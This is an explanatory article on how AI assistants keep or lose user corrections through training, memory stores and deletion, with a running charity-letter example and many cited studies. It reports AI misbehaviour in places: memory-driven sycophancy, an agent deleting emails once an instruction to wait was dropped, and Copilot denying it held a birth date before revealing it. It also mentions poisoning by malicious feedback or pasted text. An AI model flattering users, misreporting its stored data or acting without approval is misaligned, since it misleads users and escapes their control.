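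Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

where π is the probability the model assigns to the token. If "donors" had a probability of 0.6 before Amina objected and 0.03 with her objection in the context (invented figures), A is log 0.05, or about −3, and training pushes the word down. If she had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would be similar and training would change little.

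After Qwen3-8B was trained on the 14,000 real conversations, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. These gains are modest, and because they are averages over many people's requests, they don't show that any particular user's correction lasted.

In a second experiment, closer to what Amina wants, researchers trained a small model on the responses of one simulated user with fixed tastes, such as a preference for short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. After 200, the figure was more than 95%. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon followed. But at one letter a month, 50 interactions would take more than four years, while a written instruction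 can change the next letter.

#### Forgetting and uneven effects

Training a neural network on something new can damage what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kongsilp's review explains that one remedy is to limit changes to the weights that mattered for older tasks, and another is to mix old examples into the new training. A third, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. A model trained this way tends to forget less than one trained in full, but also to learn less.

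Kleine Buening and colleagues found little forgetting in their own tests. One model learned three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and retained the earlier ones. The effects of training were less even across skills and models. Training on 14,000 conversations improved Qwen3-8B on every main test. The same conversations raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score by 8.2 points but lowered its score on hard maths and coding questions by 1.2 points. A correction about writing style can therefore also change abilities that the person who made it never checks.

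Training also has to determine how widely a correction applies. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide each message into parts and sort them by their relation to the original request. They use parts that every valid answer must satisfy, such as factual corrections, to change the model's default behaviour. They use parts that select among valid answers, such as a request for a cooking analogy, to train a separate adapter that determines when a similar refinement is needed. They do not train on unclear or unrelated parts.

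Amina's correction is hard to sort because "donors" is a factual mistake for her charity but a valid choice for others, and nothing in the request "Write our monthly letter" shows which is the case. If the program classed "donors" as a mistake in every such letter, it would teach the model to write "members" even when a charity is writing to its donors.

#### Learning every night

Improvement after one round of training may not last over many rounds. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated "lives", lasting from 14 days to a year, in which a small model did 30 tasks a day and trained an adapter each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse.

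In one set of shopping tasks, learning from users' reactions failed when the judge counted polite messages such as "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as approval. Three of five lives collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five lives close to the results of training on the true outcomes. Those four fell to the level of self-judging by day 60, even though their lessons were still accurate. Kongsilp attributes the decline to the small number of lessons.

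Users can also be wrong about whether a task has succeeded. In customer-service tasks where customers couldn't see the result, the judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples the model learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. If Amina replies "Lovely, thanks!" to a letter she has only skimmed, such a system could learn the error she missed. The models were very small and the users were simulated, so larger models may be more robust, but even a perfect reading of users' reactions wouldn't reveal a fault they hadn't seen.

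*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a model with 27 billion parameters diagnoses its failures and edits its own weights without conventional training. It improved on 490 problems it had not seen before. This is evidence that a model can make a lasting change to its own skills, but the experiment concerned problems with right answers to check against, which Amina's preferences usually lack.

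### Does lasting correction need new weights?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that adjusting a language model's instructions doesn't produce the kind of learning that makes people valuable at work. In his view, people become valuable because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared adjusting a model's instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has to play from those notes alone.

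The argument is strongest for skills that people can't fully describe. After two years, Amina's deputy knows which news will interest the members, when a joke will offend someone and how much to mention money. Amina might not be able to write those judgments down, and if she could, the list would be long and full of exceptions. Practice changes how the deputy reads every new situation. Notes can also be lost in summarising, missed in retrieval or overlooked among everything else in the context, while a skill in the weights is available without any search. In the experiment with one simulated user, the trained model did as well as the same model given a full written description of the user's tastes, and sometimes better.

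One argument for context and memory is that a capable model already knows how to write a letter but lacks a few facts about one charity, which text can supply at once. Amina can read that text, limit it to certain letters, delete it when it goes out of date and take it to another company's assistant. She can't do any of this with a change spread across millions of weights. Better memory systems could also fix many of the failures described above, for example by recording where each note came from and removing notes that depend on a false one.

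The training method offers some support for this view. Its signal comes from how the model behaves when the user's response is in its context, so the model learns little from a correction it can't understand as text. Training can make a change permanent and combine many small responses, but like a memory store, it depends on the model's ability to use context.

A correction like "members, not donors" seems better suited to context or memory than to weights, because it fits in one sentence, has a known exception and may need to change if the charity does. The argument for weights is stronger for judgment that builds up over hundreds of examples, which is closer to what Patel had in mind. The experiments so far can't settle whether weights are better for that kind of judgment, because they used small models and mostly simulated users. A fair test would give months of one real person's corrections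 to a well-kept memory store and to a personal adapter, then compare the two on new work, including cases where an old correction shouldn't apply.

### Why one user shouldn't change everyone's model

Individual users shouldn't be able to change model weights they share with other people. Amina's word "members" would be wrong for most charities, and her private facts could appear in a stranger's letter. A malicious user could do more harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people might steer a model towards unsafe or misleading behaviour through repeated interaction, and that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attack.

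Shared updates are also difficult to test and undo. A company can evaluate a new model before releasing it, but it couldn't run that evaluation after every user's correction. If it discovered a bad update a month later, thousands of others might have followed, and it would be hard to remove the effect of only the bad one.

A personal adapter avoids much of this by leaving the shared weights unchanged. The nightly experiments used one adapter per simulated user, each small enough in principle to train on a user's own device. But an adapter is made for a particular model, so a new model would normally need a new adapter, though it could still read Amina's instruction file. A personal adapter can also learn the wrong thing from its user, as happened with the polite shoppers.

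### A procedure for correcting an assistant

1. **State the scope.** Say what is wrong, what is right, where it applies and why. Amina could write: "In all our letters, call people who pay a subscription 'members', because they vote at the annual meeting. The Hartley Trust gave money for the roof, so call it a donor."
2. **Edit the source.** Find where the mistake came from and change it there. That might be a line in the instruction file, a saved note or a letter template that still begins "Dear donors". If the assistant copies its greeting from the template each month, correcting only the memory store leaves the two in conflict.
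3. **Remove the derived entries.** Search the saved notes for "donor", and also for words such as "supporter" and "giving", since a reworded copy may not contain the original term. Rewrite entries that are otherwise useful, delete the rest and keep the accurate one about the trust. If the application builds a profile from old chats, it could create the wrong entry again, so look once more after the next update or delete the chats that caused it.
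4. **Check in a new session.** Ask for an ordinary letter without mentioning the correction, and read the subject line and closing as well as the greeting. Then ask for something that might have drawn on one of the derived notes, such as a plan for the first week of the month. If "donors" comes back, repeat steps 2 and 3.

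## Deciding what should not be remembered

Suppose the assistant had saved Amina's correction as "Always write 'members', not 'donors'." In December she uses the same account to help a friend's animal shelter with its Christmas appeal. The shelter has donors and no members, but the draft opens "Dear members". The application saved the note, the search found it and the model followed it, so a more reliable memory would only make mistakes like this more frequent.

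### Facts that are old, borrowed, invented or out of place

Remembering a fact can be unhelpful even when the fact is true and current. *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, in Hindustan Times, describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah who told his chatbot that he and his wife had separated so that it would leave her out of a trip it was planning. The chatbot then attributed his crowded schedule and a frustrating day at work to the divorce. He objected, but it "wouldn't let go of it". It also brought up his diet when he asked for restaurants on holiday, though he didn't plan to diet there.

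Other facts become outdated, and people rarely announce the plans they have dropped. Someone who gives up marathon training after a knee injury, for example, may never tell the chatbot, and will go on getting meal plans for a runner. Even when people do mention a change, the old preference may stay in the chatbot's memory beside the new one. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with preferences that changed during a long dialogue. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference in 16% of cases when it received the whole dialogue, and in 41% when it relied on the memory system Mem0. The smaller Qwen3-8B, also with Mem0, was right 53% of the time when the memory search returned only the new preference, and 26% when it returned both. Amina should therefore delete outdated entries as well as wrong ones.

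An assistant can also attribute what it remembers to the wrong person. If a parent asks about a child's ADHD symptoms, the assistant may later tailor productivity advice to attention difficulties that the parent doesn't have. Shared accounts make this more likely. If Amina's deputy polishes a CV on the charity's account, the assistant might mention a job search when Amina asks for help planning next year.

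An AI can treat remembered fiction as fact in the same way. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes doing a pretend investment exercise and telling the AI it was just for fun. Almost six months later, while he was planning real investments, the AI told him how much one of his imaginary shares had gained.

Nobody knows how common these mistakes are in everyday use. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a short list of facts about a user, followed by a question from an unrelated part of the user's life. An irrelevant fact distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases, and the rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. These figures greatly overstate the everyday rate, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers went wrong,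 but they do show that models differ greatly. *OP-Bench* (2026) attributes such failures to the search returning memories even when nothing stored is relevant, and to the model then giving them too much weight.

### How a remark becomes a rule

When Amina typed "members, not donors", the surrounding conversation showed that she meant her own charity's letter. A memory system often keeps one sentence without the conversation around it. That sentence alone doesn't show whose letter it was, whether she was serious, or what the assistant replied.

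People seldom phrase a remark with permanent storage in mind, because they seldom know the assistant is storing it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 65 ChatGPT users and found that the users had asked for only 84 of them (4.1%). In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), users had asked for 4.64% of 7,051 updates.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured what the missing conversation can cost. They generated chats in which a user expressed a plausible misconception to an assistant, then asked a model a question on which that misconception would lead it astray. They counted how often a model that had been right with no context switched to the user's wrong answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2:

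| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The effect on scientific questions was small. On moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens, and these were far more harmful than the full conversation. Mem0 extracted mostly what the user had said, so the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake.

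A short note can work well if it includes the circumstances. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracts with summaries of roughly the same length that covered both sides of the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and scores on a separate test of recall rose slightly. Brevity therefore doesn't explain the damage. For Amina, a better note would be "In letters for her own charity, call the supporters members", which is only a few words longer than the faulty version.

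Even when a note records its circumstances, it may not be clear how much weight to give it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) points out that the weight depends on the request. A user's liking for Sichuan food is irrelevant to the weather forecast and may be useful when ordering dinner, while being vegetarian should always affect the order.

Xiang and colleagues tested whether models can respect such limits, for example by keeping the required details in a team report even though the user prefers concise writing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 79% of the time with the whole dialogue and 28% with the memory system Mem0. The share of answers that wrongly followed the preference rose only from 17% to 21%, so most of the drop had another cause. With A-Mem, another memory system, the model did slightly better than with the whole dialogue.

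### Does a remembered user get more agreement?

Memory could also make an assistant less willing to disagree. The best-known evidence is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study led by MIT researchers. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear, or describing the world from their point of view.

Over two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 queries each in one continuous conversation. The researchers then took ten personal conflicts in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, rewrote them so that any student could plausibly have asked about them, and gave them to five models. Each model answered with no context, with a participant's conversations, and with a short memory profile based on those conversations.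 GPT-4o classified a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
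| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points. The participants' gender, their politics and how well the model understood their personality made no significant difference.

The study's design doesn't establish that knowing the user makes a model agreeable. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may matter more than the facts in the profile. Filling the context with unrelated machine-generated chats about nobody in particular also raised agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The profiles also came from a simple research method, not from the memory features of commercial products.

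Political mirroring followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten US topics, with and without access to a participant's conversations. Participants then rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Access to the conversations alone made no significant difference. But when participants said the model had inferred their politics very accurately, they rated the match about a quarter to half a point higher than when the model had declined to guess. The researchers didn't test memory profiles for this effect.

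Later work supports part of the finding. All seven memory systems that Xiang and colleagues tested made two models less accurate on factual questions when the stored memories included a misleading remark by the user. GPT-5.2 did badly in the moral test above, even though GPT-5.1 had shown no significant change in the MIT-led study. The tests differed in that one stored a specific misconception and the other used whatever the students had talked about.

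*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports contrary evidence, using moral dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit forum. Personalisation made seven of nine models more emotionally validating but didn't consistently change how they assigned blame, a measure close to the one in the MIT-led study. On the evidence so far, a stored false belief is clearly risky, while the effect of an ordinary profile depends on the model and the accompanying instructions.

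### The case for forgetting by default

Privacy is the most obvious reason not to remember something. The more an assistant stores, the more often it has to judge whether a fact belongs in the task at hand. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had wrongly disclosed about 26% of the relevant personal details at least once after 48 tasks, although special training kept this below 5%. Amina's assistant writes to several hundred people, so one bad judgment could reveal a member's illness to all of them.

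Forgetting also allows people to change. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, told Hindustan Times that chatbots build a story about a user and repeat it as though it were fact, which can "box you in". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, has drafted legislation on chatbot safety for teenagers that would require chatbots to wipe their memory between sessions, so that they can't build on a harmful state of mind.

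The third reason is independence of judgement. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that people who let a model think for them over a long period may end up in an echo chamber, though his study didn't follow anyone long enough to observe this. A simpler problem is that users usually can't tell which memories influenced an answer. If Amina once mentioned that money was tight, the assistant might steer every plan towards fundraising, and she probably wouldn't know why.

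### The case for continuity

However, forgetting means that users have to explain everything again. In the 20-session simulation described earlier, the largest model needed about a third fewer corrections when it had memory. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, criticizes how companies sell memory, but accepts that not having to explain herself each time is a real relief to someone looking after two children and a business. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites studies in which ChatGPT users valued being remembered but felt uneasy about privacy and only partly understood what ChatGPT stored.

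Memory can also improve answers. Bensal and colleagues found that a correct stored belief fixed 72% to 87% of the moral answers that were initially wrong, and 38% to 43% of the scientific ones. Despite his annoyance, Del Rosario still likes it when the chatbot remembers that his children need car seats.

Forgetting a rule can be dangerous. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails far more often when the user's instruction to wait was missing from the summary. An assistant that starts afresh each month respects Amina's privacy, but it also loses her approval rule and may send the letter without asking.

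Crude filters don't resolve this conflict. Pulipaka and colleagues tested an application that gave the model only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% cut the intrusion of irrelevant facts from 50% to 0 and agreement with stored beliefs from 88% to 14%. But the filter also removed nearly everything useful, and failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. General warnings have a similar drawback. When Xiang and colleagues told a model to use memory only when appropriate, it handled conflicts between memory and evidence better in some set-ups, but its scores on useful personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points.

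A single default for everything therefore seems wrong. The assistant should remember rules about what it may do until the user withdraws them. It should forget what she says about her moods, health, family matters and other people unless she asks it to remember.

### Four questions for each item

For everything in between, Amina can ask whom the item concerns, where it applies, when it expires and who may change it. Here is how she might answer for six things she has typed this autumn:

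| Item | Whom it concerns | Where it applies | When it expires | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Members, not donors" | Her charity's supporters, except the Hartley Trust | That charity's letters | If the charity changes how people join | Amina |
| "Wait until I reply 'send'" | Amina | Every email from the charity's account | When she withdraws it | Amina only, never the assistant |
| The annual meeting is on the 24th | The charity | The October letter | On the 25th | Whoever moves the meeting |
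| A member is in hospital | That member | One get-well card | When the card has gone | The member, so don't save it |
| The deputy's CV | The deputy | Nowhere in Amina's work | At once | The deputy |
| "Imagine we lost the roof grant" | Nobody, because it is invented | One planning exercise | At the end of the session | Nobody, so don't save it |

The last column matters because outside text, such as a pasted email, can lead an assistant to store false memories. The assistant should change Amina's rules only when she herself tells it to.

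Expiry is the hardest answer to give, since most facts don't come with a date. A rough calculation helps. Let p be the chance that a fact is still true and applies, b the benefit of using it when it does, and h the harm of using it when it doesn't. Keeping it makes sense while pb is greater than (1 − p)h, or

p > h / (b + h)

Say the assistant remembers that Tom handles the charity's events. Suppose that using an outdated name does three times as much harm as using a correct one does good, and that volunteers change jobs so the note has a 10% chance of going out of date each month (both figures are invented). The note is then worth using only while it is more than 75% likely to be right. That likelihood is 81% after two months and 73% after three, so Amina should check the note before the third month is up.

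The same formula supports keeping the approval rule. Keeping it after it has outlived its purpose adds one unnecessary click, while dropping it too early could mean having to write an apology to every member. She should keep it even if there's only a small chance that she still needs it.

### Matching the answers to the controls

The main assistants let users turn memory off and view, edit or delete at least some of what the assistant has stored. The names and menus for these controls change often. In August 2026, Grush found ChatGPT's memory list under Settings > Personalization > Manage.

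| Amina's answer | Control | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| It applies to one charity only | Separate memory for each project, where the product offers it, or a separate account | She has to start each chat in the right place |
| It concerns someone else, or it is invented | A temporary chat | She has to open it before typing, not afterwards |
| It is true, but she doesn't want to hear about it | Google's option to block specific information from coming up | Blocking a topic is not the same as deleting it |
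| It has expired or is wrong | Editing or deleting the entry | Copies may remain elsewhere |
| She wants an answer that her past doesn't influence | Turning memory off | Useful preferences stop working too |

Separate project memory would have prevented the "Dear members" mistake at the shelter. Del Rosario kept his contexts separate by using different chatbots for different parts of his life. Before relying on a temporary chat or turning memory off, Amina should check whether the approval rule still loads, because it may depend on the feature she is about to disable.

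### What deletion doesn't reach

Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete what the assistant learned from it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with 83 personal details each and had them chat with five assistants on free accounts in June and July 2026. None of the chats included a request to remember anything. After the researchers deleted the chats but left the saved memory in place, ChatGPT still had 67 of the 83 details (81%), Copilot 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%.

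The memory page isn't a complete list either. Across the assistants, it showed about 20% less on average than the researchers found by also questioning the assistants. For instance, when asked directly for a birth date, Copilot replied that it didn't have it, but then gave the date in reply to a different prompt.

The researchers then deleted both the chats and the saved memory and waited 48 hours. The assistants disclosed much less after this, but all five, including Replika, still revealed some details. A few of these, such as a person's gender, could be lucky guesses, but the researchers had chosen unusual values to make guessing unlikely. The details revealed after deletion included some about health and self-harm.

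Some copies of a user's information cannot be deleted through any memory page. Google's import tool, launched in March 2026, lets people paste a profile from another assistant into Gemini, and deleting the original does not delete the pasted copy. An email already sent stays in the recipient's inbox. If a company has trained a model on a conversation, removing the conversation's influence is even harder. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that erasure may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

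Amina can best protect the privacy of the member in hospital by leaving out the member's name, so that the assistant has nothing to delete later. She can ask for "a get-well card for someone who has just had an operation" and write the name on it herself.

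## Testing what an assistant has kept

By December, Amina has written an instruction file and cleaned up her memory page. To test whether they work, she can give the assistant the same rules at different points and compare the results. One letter isn't enough, because the assistant might have written "Dear members" anyway, and a bad letter wouldn't show what went wrong.

### One step at a time

She needs a list of rules, requests that those rules should affect, and a test account that can send email only to her. With an unrestricted account, a failed test of the approval rule would send an email to every member. The account's memory should be empty at the start of each of the first four steps.

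1. Give the rules and ask for the letter in a single message.
2. In a new session, give the same rules one at a time, with ordinary work in between, and then ask for the letter.
3. Repeat step 2, but keep working until the application has summarised the session before asking.
4. Repeat step 2, then close the session and ask in a new one.
5. Correct some of the mistakes. Ask again at once, after several more drafts, and in a new session a week later.

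| Where a rule first fails | What that implies | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One complete request | The model doesn't follow the rule as worded, so memory isn't the problem | Rewording, or a lock outside the model |
| Spread over a conversation | The rule is in the context, but other text interferes | Restating it just before the task |
| After a summary | The summary dropped or changed the rule, or the model ignored it | Pinning |
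| In a new session | Nobody saved the rule, the note distorted it, the application didn't load it, or the model ignored it | Reading the note, then pasting it in |
| Some time after a correction | An old copy of the mistake is still in use | Editing the source |

A failure in a new session has the most possible causes. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) separated them in *Know It, Act on It*, using 722 cases where an assistant with the memory system Mem0 could state a preference when asked but ignored it in a task. They first put the relevant part of the old conversation into the context. If that fixed the answer, Mem0's search had missed that part. If it didn't, they supplied the preference as a plain sentence. If the answer was then right, the model hadn't recognised the preference in the conversation, and if it was still wrong, the model had ignored an explicit statement. For preferences that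 users had stated outright, missed searches accounted for 48.7% of failures, unrecognised preferences for 34.8% and ignored statements for 16.5%. The model was GPT-4o-mini, so the shares are dated, but Amina can use the same method by pasting the saved note into the new session and asking again.

### What to count

| Measure | What she counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Rules still stated in what the model receives | All rules given |
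| Compliance | Rules the assistant follows | All rules tested |
| Relapse rate | Corrections after which the old mistake returns | Corrections that held at first |
| Wrongful application | Requests in which the assistant applies a rule that doesn't fit | Requests outside the rule's scope |

She can't always measure retention directly, because some applications hide their summaries and show only part of their memory.

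An assistant can get a corrected point wrong again without repeating the original mistake. If a user has corrected the greeting "Dear donors", a later "Dear supporters" is a different error rather than a relapse. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examined the errors ten models made after a requirement had changed, and found the replaced content in 31% of the new errors. Counting every error as a relapse would have overstated the relapse rate about threefold.

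Few published figures show how often agents relapse after a correction, and the rates vary with the task. *SecondChance* (2026) tests how agents recover from errors. On one set of tasks, the agent later undid its correction in 13 of the 84 runs where it had corrected a mistake, compared with 4 of 58 and 1 of 26 on two other sets. Even when the researchers' software made the correction for the agent, the agent undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

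Later tests matter because an immediate test is too easy. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of harmful replies, every model accepted every correction within the same session, so the researchers repeated the original prompts in new sessions on the same day and a week later. A delay alone isn't enough, because a memory store also fills up with use. *MemTrace* (2026) asked the same kinds of question early and late in a long history, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 32.6%.

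### The run without the rule

Every test needs a matching run without the rule, since an assistant can comply by habit or luck. In one set-up that Wang and colleagues used to study compaction, the summaries kept none of the rules. The model still chose the compliant answer 51.2% of the time, exactly as often as when the history had never contained the rule.

They correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

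ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

Here c_comp is compliance after compaction, c_full is compliance with the full history when the user never gave the rule, and c_ub is compliance when the rule is restated just before the test. If these are 0.62, 0.50 and 0.90, then ER = 0.12/0.40 = 0.30. The assistant complied 62% of the time, but only 30% of the improvement that the rule could have produced survived the summary. The same calculation works for a new session, with compliance in that session in place of c_comp. *AMemGym* (2026) similarly places memory scores on a scale from a random baseline to the score with perfect access to the user's information.

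ER becomes erratic when the assistant nearly always complies without being told. If it follows 18 of 20 rules by default and 19 when reminded, a single letter can change ER from 0 to 1. This makes "be polite" useless as a test rule, while "call them members" works well because the assistant is unlikely to do it unprompted.

The run without the rule must also contain no trace of it. Amina can't produce such a run by deleting the rule from October's transcript, because the assistant may have repeated it in a later reply. Wang and colleagues had this problem with constraints from real software issues and reported no ER for them. Amina has to hold the conversation again without the rule, and she should do this at every step, because earlier letters in the context can lead the assistant to write "members" even without the rule.

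The form of the test also affects the results. When Wang and colleagues let the model write replies and use tools instead of choosing between two answers, compliance without the rule fell from 43.3% to 27.8% on the same six rules. ER after compaction also fell, from 11.2% to 5.5%, though the second figure could be anywhere from −9.4% to 8.5% depending on how hard-to-classify replies are counted.

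Multiple-choice questions are especially misleading as a test of whether an assistant applies a preference where it shouldn't. *PairPref* (2026) gave eight models pairs of situations, with a preference that applied in only one of each pair. Seven could tell the situations apart in multiple choice, but when they wrote their own answers, all eight applied the preference in both situations in most pairs. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), supplying the right preference raised how often an assistant chose the correct settings from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies in which it behaved well rose only from 24% to 59%. These results give Amina another reason to test with a real letter to the Hartley Trust.

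### How little twenty rules can prove

Suppose the assistant keeps 17 of 20 rules, or 85%. With so few rules, the underlying rate could be much lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a proportion p measured in n tests:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the formula gives (0.946 ± 0.184)/1.192, or about 64% to 95%. An assistant that kept 14 of 20 would have a range of 48% to 85%, so Amina couldn't be confident that the one that kept 17 was better. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but ten letters written from the same summary are closer to one test of that summary than to ten.

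Even if the assistant passes all 20 runs, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 100%. To be 95% confident that it breaks the approval rule less than 1% of the time, she would need about 300 runs without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Setting the email program to block unapproved messages would take less work.

### Amina's results

In this invented test, Amina uses 20 rules, with four in each letter. The full set of runs takes 55 letters, so a developer would automate it. Someone with one afternoon could test four rules in 11 letters, although this would reveal only large differences.

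| Step | Rules present | Followed | Followed with no rule given | Followed when restated | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete request | 20 | 19 | 8 | – | – |
| Spread over a conversation | 20 | 16 | 8 | 19 | 0.73 |
| After a summary | 11 | 13 | 9 | 18 | 0.44 |
| New session | 15 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 0.36 |

"Rules present" means present in the conversation or summary for the first three steps, and on the memory page for the last.

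The rule "Keep it to one page" failed even in the complete request. Saving it more carefully won't help, so she rewrites it as a word limit. The assistant followed 19 of the 20 rules in the complete request and 16 when they were spread out. The uncertainty ranges for these results, 76% to 99% and 58% to 92%, overlap, so the difference could be chance.

The summary kept 11 of the 20 rules in the conversation (95% confidence interval 34% to 74%). The assistant followed nine of those 11. It also followed four of the nine missing rules, about as many as its habits would explain, so its overall compliance of 13 out of 20 understates how many rules the summary lost.

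In the new session, the memory page lists 15 rules, but the assistant follows only nine of them, along with two rules that it hadn't saved. When Amina pastes in the other six saved rules, the assistant follows five. The application had stored those five without loading them, so she moves them to the instruction file.

She then corrects ten mistakes and tests 12 requests that the rules shouldn't affect, such as letters for her friend's animal shelter:

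| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Corrections that held at once | 9 of 10 |
| Old mistake back within five drafts | 1 of those 9 |
| Old mistake back by the following week, including the first | 2 of those 9 |
| A different mistake on a corrected point | 1 of those 9 |
| Rule wrongly applied | 4 of 12 |
| The same wording with no rules given | 1 of 12 |

The relapse rate is 2 in 9, or 22%, with a range of 6% to 55%. That range is too wide for comparing assistants, but she can trace the two specific mistakes. The four wrong applications are more useful as examples than as a percentage. If three of them greet the shelter with "Dear members", one note needs a narrower scope.

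### What the public benchmarks ask

Researchers usually compare memory systems on two public tests from 2024. One of them, LoCoMo, has ten long conversations, averaging 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens each. According to *AMA* (2026), researchers commonly use a set of 1,540 LoCoMo questions: 841 need one fact, 282 combine several facts, 321 are about time, and 96 also need general knowledge.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant. They test whether a system can find a detail, combine information from several sessions, reason about dates, recognize that a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the history lacks the information. Each question comes with a history of about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and 1.5 million in the long one. The user often reveals facts in passing, for example by asking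 about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. On a sample of questions with much shorter histories, ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 57.7% correctly in 2024, while the same model answered 91.8% correctly when it received the whole history at once.

The best reported scores are now much higher. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) claims 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo for its own system and calls both tests nearly saturated. Mem0, another memory system, scored 84.0% on LongMemEval in *MemDerive* (2026), but 56.6% and 59.4% with two smaller or cheaper models in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026). A published score therefore depends on the model and test procedure as well as the memory system, and the memory system may not matter most.

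LoCoMo's answer key also has errors. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 wrong answers among the 1,540, so a perfect system would score only about 93.6%. Agent Zero Memory reports that same score, so if it used the same questions, any further gain might come from matching the wrong answers. The auditors make a competing memory product, but *LazyMem* (2026) found a similar error rate, with 19 wrong answers among 314 questions. The auditors also point out that LongMemEval's standard version fits in a modern context window, so a model can do well with no memory system. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) avoids this with histories of 25 to 115 million tokens, but it tests agents that work on websites.

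### A question gives the rule away

For Amina, the main weakness of both tests is that almost every item is a question about the past. A system can tell from "What does Amina call her supporters?" that there is something to look up, but it can't tell that from her request for a letter.

Feng and colleagues tested the same preferences with direct questions, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and separately with tasks to which they were relevant, such as planning a spring picnic. Models given no history answered fewer than 3% of the direct questions correctly, so a correct answer was good evidence of memory. Even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

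The gap is wider when the user only implies the constraint. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added cases such as one in which a user is avoiding distractions before an exam and later asks whether to start a new TV series. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8% on the original LoCoMo questions and 26.1% on the added cases. Amina's rules are more explicit, and a reasonable person might recommend the series anyway, so the lower score is a poor guide to how often her assistant will fail.

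*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) tests whether an agent acts on what a user mentioned earlier. In one task, a user mentions buying coffee at Blue Bottle when she is out early, and later says, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." The agent passes only if it orders from Blue Bottle. The best combination tested, which used GPT-5.6 Luna and the memory system Mem0, completed 70.7% of 600 such tasks. Mem0 with Claude Sonnet 5 in a different agent program completed 32.3%.

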